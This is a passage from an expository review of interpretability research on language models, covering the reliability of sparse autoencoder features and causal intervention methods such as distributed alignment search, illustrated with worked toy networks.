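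Absorption is one way a latent can miss inputs it should respond to. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such misses in general. They showed a language model some texts that activate a latent, had it write similar ones, and measured the latent's sensitivity as the share of new texts on which it fired. Of 1,347 latents with very good interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts. Poorly matched texts don't explain these failures, since human judges rated 79 percent of the new texts that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from the originals, against 83 percent for texts that did activate it. Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew wider.

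To find out what a wider SAE adds, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They then moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones (*stitching*). Some of these latents lowered the reconstruction error by adding information that the smaller SAE lacked, which shows that the smaller SAEs are incomplete. For example, the 1,536-latent SAE has a latent for "make sure" with no counterpart in the 768-latent one. Other latents raised the error because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already had, and these worked only as replacements for the latents they resembled.

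Some of the replacements resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, as a "blue cube" latent would resemble both "blue" and "cube". Leask and colleagues therefore trained a second SAE, which they call a *meta-SAE*, on the directions of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It split a direction for Albert Einstein into latents for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with E. Given descriptions of the latents that made up a direction, a language model picked the right direction from five options 73 percent of the time.

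That is far better than the 20 percent it would get by guessing, and good evidence that many latents are not atomic as directions. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in those directions, so the parts leave out nearly half of what distinguishes one latent from another. A network could also store Einstein as a separate unit and still place its direction near the directions for science and German.

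### Changing only the random seed

If the dictionary depended only on the network, two training runs with different random starting weights should produce the same one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then used an algorithm to pair latents across the two SAEs so that overall similarity was as high as possible, once comparing encoder weights and once comparing decoder directions.

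They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Only 42 percent of the latents met this standard. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Even with nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Agreement improved with longer training and fell as the SAEs got wider. SAEs with the original penalty agreed more than TopK ones. Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret, so a latent with a clear label may not appear in another SAE. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

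Later work suggests that SAEs disagree mostly about the latents that matter least. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how many of the other 95 contained a close match for each latent. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 percent of them, but most latents recurred either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. These percentages don't conflict with those of Paulo and Belrose, because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ. The latents that rarely recurred were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments, punctuation and capital letters. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction, and to GPT-2's predictions when it ran on that reconstruction, than removing the stable latents did, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

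The unstable latents together spanned roughly the same subspace in every run, so they were not simply noise. For example, two latents can span a plane using any two directions in it that don't lie on one line. If the data don't favour one pair, the pair each SAE learns depends on its starting weights, so different runs learn different latents that span the same plane.

Training 96 SAEs to find out which latents to trust takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict stability from a single run. Their best predictor was *neighbour crowding*, the average cosine similarity between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. When one stable and one unstable latent are chosen at random, crowding correctly predicts which is stable 82 percent of the time, compared with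 61 percent for how often a latent fires. Six such statistics combined reach 87 percent.

Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, that isolated directions would be the ones every run had to find. The matches seem to be real, even though a crowded region might supply a match for almost anything, because the matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches were almost uncorrelated. However, all the runs saw the data in the same order, which probably made them easier to match. Stability also depended heavily on the number of active latents (k). About 64 percent of latents were stable at k = 64, but only 3 percent were at k = 256.

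Good reconstruction does not show that an SAE has found a network's own features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed Gemma 2 2B's activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2 percent of its latents strictly matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29 percent did. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that runs on different amounts of data will converge on the same dictionary, provided that training finds the best solutions and that all the best solutions contain the same latents. The proof assumes the second condition, which is the point in dispute.

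### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, try to derive that missing step. Their only postulate is a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis. It says that there are M directions, the columns of a matrix A, such that the network's representation of every input x is exactly

f(x) = A z(x)

In their notation, f(x) is the network's representation, not the activations of an SAE. The list z(x) contains M non-negative numbers, at most K of which are nonzero. The directions must also be distinct enough that no combination of up to 2K of them comes close to cancelling out. The representation then determines z(x), because if two different combinations of up to K directions gave the same result, their difference would be a combination of at most 2K directions that cancels exactly. Peng and colleagues call the M directions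 and their activations *atoms*.

Their uniqueness theorem needs one more condition, which they call *richness*. For any K atoms, the inputs on which only those atoms are active must vary enough in the atoms' strengths that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all of these inputs. For K = 2, this means that no finite number of lines through the origin contains all the points for a given pair of atoms.

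Now consider a rival dictionary that also reproduces every representation exactly and whose directions are just as distinct. The theorem has three consequences:

- The rival can't describe every input with fewer than K active directions.
- If it has M directions and uses at most K of them per input, it is the same dictionary in a different order.
- If it has fewer than M directions, some input requires at least 2K of them.

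The theorem does not rule out a larger dictionary that uses K or more directions per input, or a dictionary of the same size that uses more than K.

Real SAEs are too small to hold all the atoms, and they reconstruct only approximately. A second theorem, the *recovery principle*, covers this case. Suppose an SAE has m latents, uses the right number K of them per input, and has an error within a constant factor of the best possible. It will then closely match every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak, because if the frequency of the *i*-th most common atom falls off as 1/*i*², the number of atoms guaranteed grows only as the square root of m, and a dictionary four times as large only doubles it. In simulations, SAEs recovered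 a much larger share of the atoms than the theorem guarantees.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the embeddings of 90 million texts.

The first prediction is that latents persist as SAEs grow. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73 percent of the directions for the Gemini model and 69 percent for the other model had a match of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts share latents. The researchers split the data in several ways, for instance by whether a dataset was built from Wikipedia. Between 26 and 59 percent of directions matched, compared with at most 15 percent, and typically 1 percent, for principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest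 variation. The gap suggests that the overlap isn't just a consequence of similar texts.

The third and least expected prediction is that a broad latent lost to splitting should return once the SAE is large enough. For example, a family might have three atoms, "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with one latent for the family will learn a mixture that fires for every pet. With two, it does best by learning "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no single latent fires for pets in general. With three, it can learn a latent for each atom, including "pet".

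SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents were best at detecting properties at every level of labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. In the Gemini results for words that start with "a", detection fell and then recovered as the SAEs grew, as predicted. With 512 latents, the best latent for "a" caught 96 percent of the words starting with "ab". With 2,048 it caught 24 percent, and with 131,072 it caught 95 percent. But the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents per input as the largest. They accept that too strict a limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting. This fits the theory, which requires the right K, but it suggests that SAE size has less effect on splitting.

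The theory also reverses the interpretation of the meta-SAE. Leask and colleagues described the latents of a large SAE as compounds of a smaller one's latents, whereas Peng and colleagues describe the latents of a small SAE as mixtures of a large one's. In their SAE with 4,096 latents, one latent fires for mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which have separate latents in the largest SAE. If each set of directions is roughly a combination of the other, linear algebra can't determine which set contains the atoms without the extra assumptions about sparsity and size.

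### The assumptions behind uniqueness

The uniqueness theorem depends mainly on richness, which the eggs and cubes lack. "Blue" and "cube" always occur together at the same strengths, so a single "blue cube" latent can replace the pair. If the cubes varied independently in how pale and how regular they were, no finite set of compound latents could reconstruct every object using only one latent per object.

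Strictly speaking, no model that reads texts of limited length can satisfy the condition when K is 2 or more, because it has only finitely many possible inputs, and finitely many points always fit on finitely many lines. This may not matter much in practice, since the most obvious rival, with one latent for every possible text, would be impractically large. The more realistic worry is that many atoms hardly ever vary independently, as with a parent and its child.

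Peng and colleagues prove a separate theorem for hierarchies, which guarantees that latents fire on the right inputs but not that they have the right directions. It assumes that the child is sometimes more active than its parent. In the experiment by Chanin and colleagues, parent and child both had strength 1, so the SAE could subtract the child's activation from the parent's and get exactly zero, which made absorption possible. If the child were stronger, the subtraction would give a negative activation, which an SAE doesn't allow. Whether children are stronger than parents in real networks is an empirical question.

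A further assumption is that training gets close to the best possible error with the right K, although nobody knows K in advance. This makes the theory hard to refute with existing SAEs, because one can attribute splitting, absorption or instability to the wrong K. The same goes for the result that sensitivity falls with width. Still, some evidence about seeds fits only loosely. If frequency determines which atoms an SAE recovers, the frequency with which a latent fires should be a good guide to its stability, and Lim and colleagues found that it was a poor one. (They excluded the rarest latents, and a latent's frequency is only a stand-in for an atom's, so this counts mildly against the theory.)

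### Agreement between dictionaries and use by the network

Even if every well-trained SAE found the same latents, that wouldn't be enough to show that they were the network's own features. The SAEs would all have analysed the same activations with the same objective, so their agreement would be evidence about the activations. In the thirteen-unit network, for example, any SAE with four latents that reconstructed the first hidden layer perfectly, with as little activity as possible, would find one latent for each unit. Yet, as we saw, the network gives the same output when the first two units exchange their activations.

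The tests by Peng and colleagues are even further from showing that the model uses the features. They study embeddings, which are the model's final output, so no later layer can use their features. Peng and colleagues call the internal activations of language models a natural next step. The comparison with PCA helps rule out one trivial source of agreement between the SAEs, but much of that agreement could still come from structure in the texts. Gerasimov and colleagues mention work by Heap and others in which SAEs trained on transformers with random weights also produced latents with plausible explanations.

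Lim and colleagues say that their matched latents respond to the same inputs but may play different causal roles, which only interventions can reveal. Removing the stable latents makes GPT-2's predictions worse, which gives some causal evidence. It shows that those latents jointly carry information GPT-2 relies on, but removing the same information would harm predictions whichever directions were used to describe it. An SAE trained only to reconstruct activations has no access to the weights that act on them, and some researchers decompose the weights instead.

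Another approach tests which latents are related to a given property, without requiring a complete dictionary. If 32,768 latents were all unrelated to sentiment, a test with a 5 percent error rate would still flag about 1,600 of them by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls for this with *knockoffs*. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent's activations that has the same correlations with the other latents but is generated without using the labels. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from the latents and their knockoffs together, and each latent's score is the size of its own weight minus the size of its knockoff's.

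A latent that adds nothing is as likely to score below zero as above it. The researcher therefore uses the number of strongly negative scores to estimate how many strongly positive ones are due to chance, and sets the threshold accordingly. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents of an SAE on Pythia 70M against 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, aiming for at most 10 percent false discoveries on average. The method selected 129 latents.

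The guarantee depends on knowing how the latents' activations are distributed. Enkhbayar approximated them with a bell-shaped distribution, although an SAE's activations can't be negative and are often exactly zero. He also describes the other 75 percent of latents as noise or spurious correlation. That doesn't follow, because a latent for punctuation or place names can be genuine but unrelated to sentiment. Like a successful probe, selection doesn't show that the network uses the latent.

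## Testing causal structure by intervention

To find out whether a network uses a property it encodes, researchers change the activations that encode the property and see how the output changes. The result is evidence for or against an explanation only if the explanation predicts a particular change. Researchers therefore represent both the explanation and the network as *causal models* and check whether corresponding changes to the two have corresponding effects.

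### Networks as causal models

A causal model consists of variables and mechanisms. Each variable has a range of possible values, and its *mechanism* is the function that computes its value from those of other variables. To run the model, we set the inputs and compute the remaining variables in order. A *hard intervention* replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. The variable then keeps that value regardless of its usual causes, and the variables that depend on it still respond through their own mechanisms.

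A neural network already has this form, because each unit computes its activation from earlier units. In the thirteen-unit network from Geiger and colleagues, call the first row of hidden units h₁ to h₄, the second row g₁ to g₄ and the output y. The mechanisms are:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)
- g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) and g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)
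- g₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) and g₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)
- y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄)

The answer is "yes" when y is 0 and "no" when y is positive. The explanation we want to test is the circuit described earlier. Its variable b₁ is 1 if x₁ equals x₂ and 0 otherwise, b₂ is defined the same way for x₃ and x₄, and the output c is 1 ("yes") if b₁ equals b₂.

The second row depends only on the sums h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄, which show whether each pair matches. That leaves four cases:

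| First pair | Second pair | h₁ + h₂ | h₃ + h₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| differ | match | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no |
| match | differ | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| differ | differ | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

In the last row the weighted sum is −1.98, which the ReLU turns into 0. The answers would be the same without the −0.99 weights, since g₁ + g₂ is already 0 when both pairs differ. The larger version of the network in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) needs such weights because its inputs are shapes encoded by arbitrary numbers, so two mismatched pairs can differ by different amounts. Without the subtraction, the network would then wrongly answer "no".

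### Ablation and interchange

The simplest intervention is *ablation*, which replaces an activation with a fixed value, usually zero or the unit's average over many inputs. If we set h₁ and h₂ to zero, the network treats x₁ and x₂ as matching on every input, so it gives the wrong output on the eight inputs where they differ.

Replacing the two units with their averages has the opposite effect. Each unit is 1 on four of the sixteen inputs, so its average is 0.25 and the sum is 0.5. If x₃ and x₄ match, y is 0.005 and the answer is "no". If they differ, y is 0 and the answer is "yes". The network now treats x₁ and x₂ as *different* on every input, and it gets the other eight inputs wrong. Both ablations cut accuracy from 100 to 50 percent, so the units matter, but we can't tell what they encode from either accuracy figure.

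An interchange intervention is more informative because the replacement value comes from a real input with a known property. The researcher chooses a *base* input, on which the network will run, and a *source* input, which supplies the replacement activations. Take (1, 1, 0, 0) as the base and (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source:

1. On the base, all four units of the first hidden row are 0. Both pairs match, y is 0, and the answer is "yes".
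2. On the source, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0.
3. We run the base again with h₁ and h₂ fixed at the source's values. Now g₁ and g₃ are 1, g₂ and g₄ are 0, and y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The answer changes to "no".
4. We do the same in the circuit. On the source, b₁ is 0. Copying that value into the base, where b₂ is 1, makes c equal 0, which also means "no".

This source's own answer is also "no", so the swap could simply have copied that answer into the base. Using (1, 0, 1, 0) as the source instead rules this out. Both of its pairs differ, so its answer is "yes", the same as the base's. If the first two hidden units encode only the relation between x₁ and x₂, copying them into the base should change the answer to "no", and it does.

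### When an algorithm is an abstraction of a network

One successful swap doesn't show that the network implements the circuit. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define the full relation with two translations. One of them, τ, turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm H is an *exact transformation* of the network L if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

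τ(Run(L with *i*)) = Run(H with ω(*i*))

where Run gives the values of all the variables once the model has run. The left side intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. The right side translates the intervention first and then runs the algorithm. The two must always agree, including when *i* only sets the inputs.

This definition puts few limits on how the translations work. *Constructive abstraction* also requires the algorithm's variables to correspond to parts of the network. Each high-level variable X has its own set of low-level variables, Π_X, and a function π_X that translates their values into a value of X. The sets can't overlap, though some low-level variables may belong to none of them. Together, the functions π_X determine both τ and ω, and H is a constructive abstraction of L if it is an exact transformation of L under this τ and ω.

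For the equality circuit, Π for b₁ is {h₁, h₂}, and its function maps (0, 0) to 1 and both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 0. The units h₃ and h₄ correspond to b₂ in the same way, y corresponds to c, and the second hidden row corresponds to nothing. Geiger and colleagues show that every such alignment amounts to three operations: ignoring some variables (here g₁ to g₄), merging others into groups (h₁ with h₂, and h₃ with h₄), and merging some of a group's values, as when (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "differ".

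Merging values can improve a causal explanation as well as shorten it. Geiger and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Likewise, the network doesn't answer "no" specifically because h₁ is 1, since it would have given the same answer if h₂ had been 1 instead.

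We can check the circuit exhaustively because there are only 16 possible inputs. Swapping one pair of hidden units gives 16 bases × 16 sources × 2 pairs = 512 interventions, and swapping both pairs from separate sources gives another 16³ = 4,096. In each intervention, h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄ are each 0 or 1, because a real input produced each pair's values. Every intervention therefore falls under one of the four rows in the table, and the network's output matches the circuit's in all four.

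The claim covers only values that a pair of units takes on some input. No input makes h₁ and h₂ both 1. If we force them to 1 while x₃ and x₄ match, y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the network answers "no", as if x₁ and x₂ differed. A translation that counted the pair as matching whenever h₁ equals h₂ would be right about every value that occurs and wrong about this one. Geiger and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the translation undefined for values that no input produces. (In trained networks, even a swap can produce unfamiliar states, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* discusses.)

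Trained networks rarely pass such a test on every intervention, so researchers usually report *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network outputs what the algorithm predicts. If base and source are always the same input, IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy, with the algorithm's outputs taken as correct.

The toy network's IIA is 100 percent with the right alignment. If we wrongly assign b₁ to h₁ alone, 176 of the 256 possible swaps still give the predicted answer, an IIA of 69 percent. Most of the failures involve sources in which x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, because only h₂ responds to that mismatch. Even an intervention that changes nothing would score 50 percent, since half of all sources have the same value of b₁ as the base. An IIA well above zero can therefore be weak evidence for an alignment, so we need to compare it with the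 score of an intervention that changes nothing on the same pairs.

### Searching for the right directions

Unlike the toy network, trained networks generally don't give each variable units of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can hide a simple algorithm. They use a network that computes "x₁ and x₂" for inputs of 0 and 1, with two hidden units:

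- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The numbers are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees. The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive. It is correct on all four inputs.

Suppose we assume that h₁ stores x₁. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), replacing h₁ should make the answer "true". But h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, and the result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false". That one failure is enough to refute the alignment, although the other fifteen combinations of base and source all come out right and the IIA is 94 percent. (The algorithm predicts "false" for twelve of the sixteen, so a high score is easy to get.)

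The variable x₁ lies along the direction (0.94, 0.34), since 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁ whatever x₂ is. If we swap only the part of the activations along this direction, the hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28, the result is 0.08, and the answer is "true". Every other swap along this direction works too. So the network implements the algorithm, and the first test failed only because it treated single units as variables.

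A swap along a direction usually changes many units at once, and how much it changes them depends on their current values, so it is not a hard intervention on the units. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that it is a hard intervention on the rotated coordinates, and that it has the two properties that make ordinary hard interventions modular. We can set two different coordinates in either order and get the same result, and if we set one coordinate twice, only the second setting counts.

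*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds the directions by training. Let R be a matrix whose columns are k perpendicular directions of length 1. The intervention replaces the base's activations with

h_new = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

Here Rᵀ measures how far source and base differ along each of the k directions, and R turns those differences back into changes in the units. The part of the base's activations perpendicular to all k directions stays the same.

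DAS begins with arbitrary directions and a set of base and source inputs. For each pair, the proposed algorithm determines the answer the network should give after the swap. DAS performs the swap, runs the rest of the network, and adjusts R by gradient descent to make that answer more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures IIA on held-out pairs.

Researchers still have to choose the layer and the number of directions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns the number of directions by giving each rotated coordinate an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of it to swap. A more flexible alignment map could also replace the rotation, but if the map is unrestricted, it is doubtful that success means anything.

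### What the search has found in trained networks

In an early experiment in 2023, Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained an ordinary feed-forward network to solve the equality task perfectly. They found no exact match when they treated sets of hidden units as the circuit's variables, but after they applied a learned rotation to a hidden layer, the same circuit reached an IIA of 100 percent.

They got the same score for a language model that they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differed in a single word. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which represented whether the differing word in the first sentence implies its counterpart in the second (as "dog" implies "mammal").

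The two perfect scores reflect different kinds of structure. In the language model, the directions that seemed to encode the relation between the words could be broken down into one representation of each word. Swapping those directions changed the relation only because it changed both words. Geiger and colleagues found no such breakdown in the equality network, and they concluded that it represents "these two are equal" separately from the objects it compares. A network can therefore have an IIA of 100 percent for a variable while storing only the components from which a later layer computes it, so the score alone does not show that the variable is primitive.

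DAS doesn't always succeed. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applied Boundless DAS to two versions of a language model that solve four-digit arithmetic problems, to find where the model stores the carry from one column to the next. It used pairs of problems in which exchanging the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. On new problems, the best interventions produced the predicted answer only 1.6 percent of the time in one version and 12.5 percent in the other.

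That result shows that DAS can't make a language model behave like an arbitrary algorithm, at least when the intervention has to swap a linear subspace and work on new inputs. It is weaker evidence that the model has no carry variable, because the carry might be somewhere the search did not cover, or in a form that no linear subspace captures.

When a DAS search succeeds, the evidence is an effect that the intervention was trained to produce. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) avoids this in small networks that manipulate sequences of letters. Its method, DISCOVER, first fits a description of the activations in terms of which letter fills which position. It then uses that description to calculate how the activations should change if one letter changed, and makes the edit. The paper reports near-perfect accuracy across several architectures and tasks. I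 find this more impressive than the same accuracy from DAS would be, because the fitting procedure never used the effects of the edits.

A middle course is to find the variables with one method and test them with another. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) first used a simpler surrogate model to identify the cues that language models seem to rely on when comparing quantities. It then used DAS to test whether the models represent differences in number and in unit, and whether those differences affect their answers. DAS still trains the intervention, but the researchers don't have to invent the algorithm from scratch.

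### What an intervention adds to a probe

Like probing, DAS learns directions from examples and needs a researcher to name the variable in advance. A probe succeeds if it can predict a property from the activations, whereas DAS succeeds only if the network's later layers respond to the swap as the algorithm predicts.

Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property in a given task. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to do the task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. A successful probe establishes the first condition, and interventions can test the other two.

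In the toy network, h₁ and h₂ carry information about which of x₁ and x₂ is larger, but the network doesn't use it. For the property "x₁ and x₂ differ", the earlier swap with (1, 1, 0, 0) as the base shows that these units meet all three conditions. The swap made h₁ and h₂ indicate that x₁ and x₂ differed when they were equal, and the network gave the wrong answer that this error should cause.

A probe that relies on information the network ignores may fail when the inputs change, because a correlation in the training data need not hold elsewhere. A variable that produces the behaviour should predict it more reliably. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* by trying to predict when a language model's answer would be right.

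One of Huang and colleagues' tasks asks whether a price lies between two bounds. Another gives a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The algorithm proposed for the second task has a variable that records whether the answer is the first or the second name. They first used DAS to locate such variables on inputs that the model, usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered correctly.

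Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, copies the variable's value from each new input into several old inputs that the model is known to answer correctly. If the new input sets the variable to "first name", the model should answer each old input with the first name in that old input. The more reliably this happens, the higher the estimated probability that the model's answer to the new input is right. Unlike an ordinary correctness probe, the method needs no examples of wrong answers.

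Huang and colleagues then altered the inputs in ways that shouldn't affect the correct answer but made the model less accurate, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign or changing the language of the names. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Prices, familiar inputs | Prices, new currency format | Names, familiar inputs | Names, new language |
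|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Probe on the prompt's last token | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

On familiar prices, the probe did better than counterfactual simulation. With the new currency format, the probe did little better than guessing, while counterfactual simulation's score fell by only about 0.05. Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of ten such changes across five tasks.

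Part of the advantage comes from knowing where the variable is. When Huang and colleagues trained an ordinary correctness probe on the located variable instead of the last token, its score for names in a new language rose from 0.607 to 0.806. That is still well below 0.997, so the swaps themselves also seem to help.

The method did best where the researchers knew the algorithm. On familiar multiple-choice questions from many subjects, which share little beyond their format, it did no better than the model's confidence. In an instruction-following task with longer prompts, confidence scored 0.931 and counterfactual simulation 0.860.

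Variables with higher IIA generally predicted better, but some representations in early layers had a high IIA and still predicted poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early variables correctly whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. A variable can cause the answer and still be of little use for predicting mistakes if the mistakes happen later. They therefore propose predictive success as a further criterion for choosing between variables with similar IIA.

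Evidence from research on code correctness is more mixed. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) asked two language models whether programs were correct and tried to predict when those verdicts could be trusted. They used DAS to find directions that control the verdict, training it only on programs the model had judged correctly. They then tested several predictors on programs written in a different language from the training examples.

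For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the best predictor was a probe restricted to the directions that DAS had found. It scored 0.09 higher than the model's own confidence and, on average, 0.04 higher than the best method without causal information. For the other model, gpt-oss-20b, no method was clearly best, and no predictor of verdicts transferred reliably from one set of programming tasks to another.

Campos and colleagues also compared the learned directions with random ones, and concluded that the gain came from the directions and not from performing swaps. Huang and colleagues, in contrast, found that their version of the confined probe was usually worse than counterfactual simulation. The tasks may explain the difference. In the sentence about Mary and John, the located variable is a step on the way to the answer, and the swap tests whether the model can still complete the remaining steps. Campos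 and colleagues located the verdict itself, at the position where the model is about to give it, so a swap leaves little computation to test.

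## What a successful intervention does not show

An intervention can have the expected effect, or no effect, and still mislead us about the mechanism. Suppose we run the thirteen-unit network on the base input (0, 1, 0, 0) and replace only h₁ with its value from the source input (1, 0, 0, 0). The first two inputs differ in both cases, so under the equality circuit, the answer should stay "no", and it does. But the swap leaves h₁ and h₂ both at 1, a state that, as we saw, no input produces.

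### States that no input produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interventions often create *divergent* states, which lie outside the network's natural range of activations. Suppose the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the second coordinate of its topmost point gives a point 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains the result of every possible swap of coordinates between its points.

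Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in language models for three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. With all three, the edited activations differed more from natural ones than two sets of natural activations differed from each other.

Some divergence is harmless. Later weights may cancel the change, or later layers may use only the sign of a number, so that replacing 2 with 5 creates an unfamiliar combination of values without changing the network's behaviour. Divergence is harmful (Grant and colleagues say "pernicious") when it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of that kind.

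In their example, four units feed three ReLU units, and the network answers "A" if the sum of those three is positive. Inputs of class A produce the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The mean A state minus the mean B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network answers "A". This doesn't show how the network distinguishes the classes, because the entire sum comes from the third ReLU unit, which adds the first two numbers and subtracts the other two. This unit outputs 0.5 on the edited state and 0 on all four natural ones, so the network never uses it to recognise A.

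An edit can also have an effect that appears only in contexts the researcher did not test. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and an extra input from the context. After the edit, the answer changes from A to C once the extra input exceeds 0.75, whereas no value below 1 produces C without the edit. Testing only with the extra input at zero would miss this effect.

Whether a divergence matters depends on the claim. The edit shows that these activations can change the answer, but not that the network normally recognises A this way.

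To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training of DAS, the *counterfactual latent loss*. The proposed algorithm specifies which value each variable should have after a swap. The researcher averages natural states in which the variables have those values, and the loss penalises edited states that are far from this average. In an experiment with a language model of 7 billion weights, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering the IIA. In a small artificial task, a version of the loss also produced directions that transferred better to classes not used in the search.

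A hidden pathway can still be active when divergence is reduced, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. An average of natural states may not itself be natural. In the example, the average of the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which gives a score of zero, so the network does not classify it as A.

Researchers can check for the problem more directly by reporting how far the edited states are from natural ones, listing the units that become active only after the edit, and repeating the intervention in contexts not used in the search. Listing the newly active units would have immediately revealed the third ReLU unit.

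### Patching through a dormant pathway

A learned direction can produce a particularly misleading divergence. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 for negative film reviews and 0 for positive ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, although the network would output "negative" if it ever exceeded 0.25. The network's actual output must therefore depend on something else.

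Suppose the base is a positive review with state (0, 0) and the source is a negative one with state (1, 0). Copying the whole state gives (1, 0), and the answer doesn't change. But swapping only along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) does change it. The two states differ by 0.71 along that direction, so the swap adds 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71), which gives (0.5, 0.5). The second unit is now above 0.25, so the answer becomes "negative". The original states differ only in the first unit, which doesn't affect the answer, but the swap turns part of that difference into a signal on the second unit, which normally carries none.

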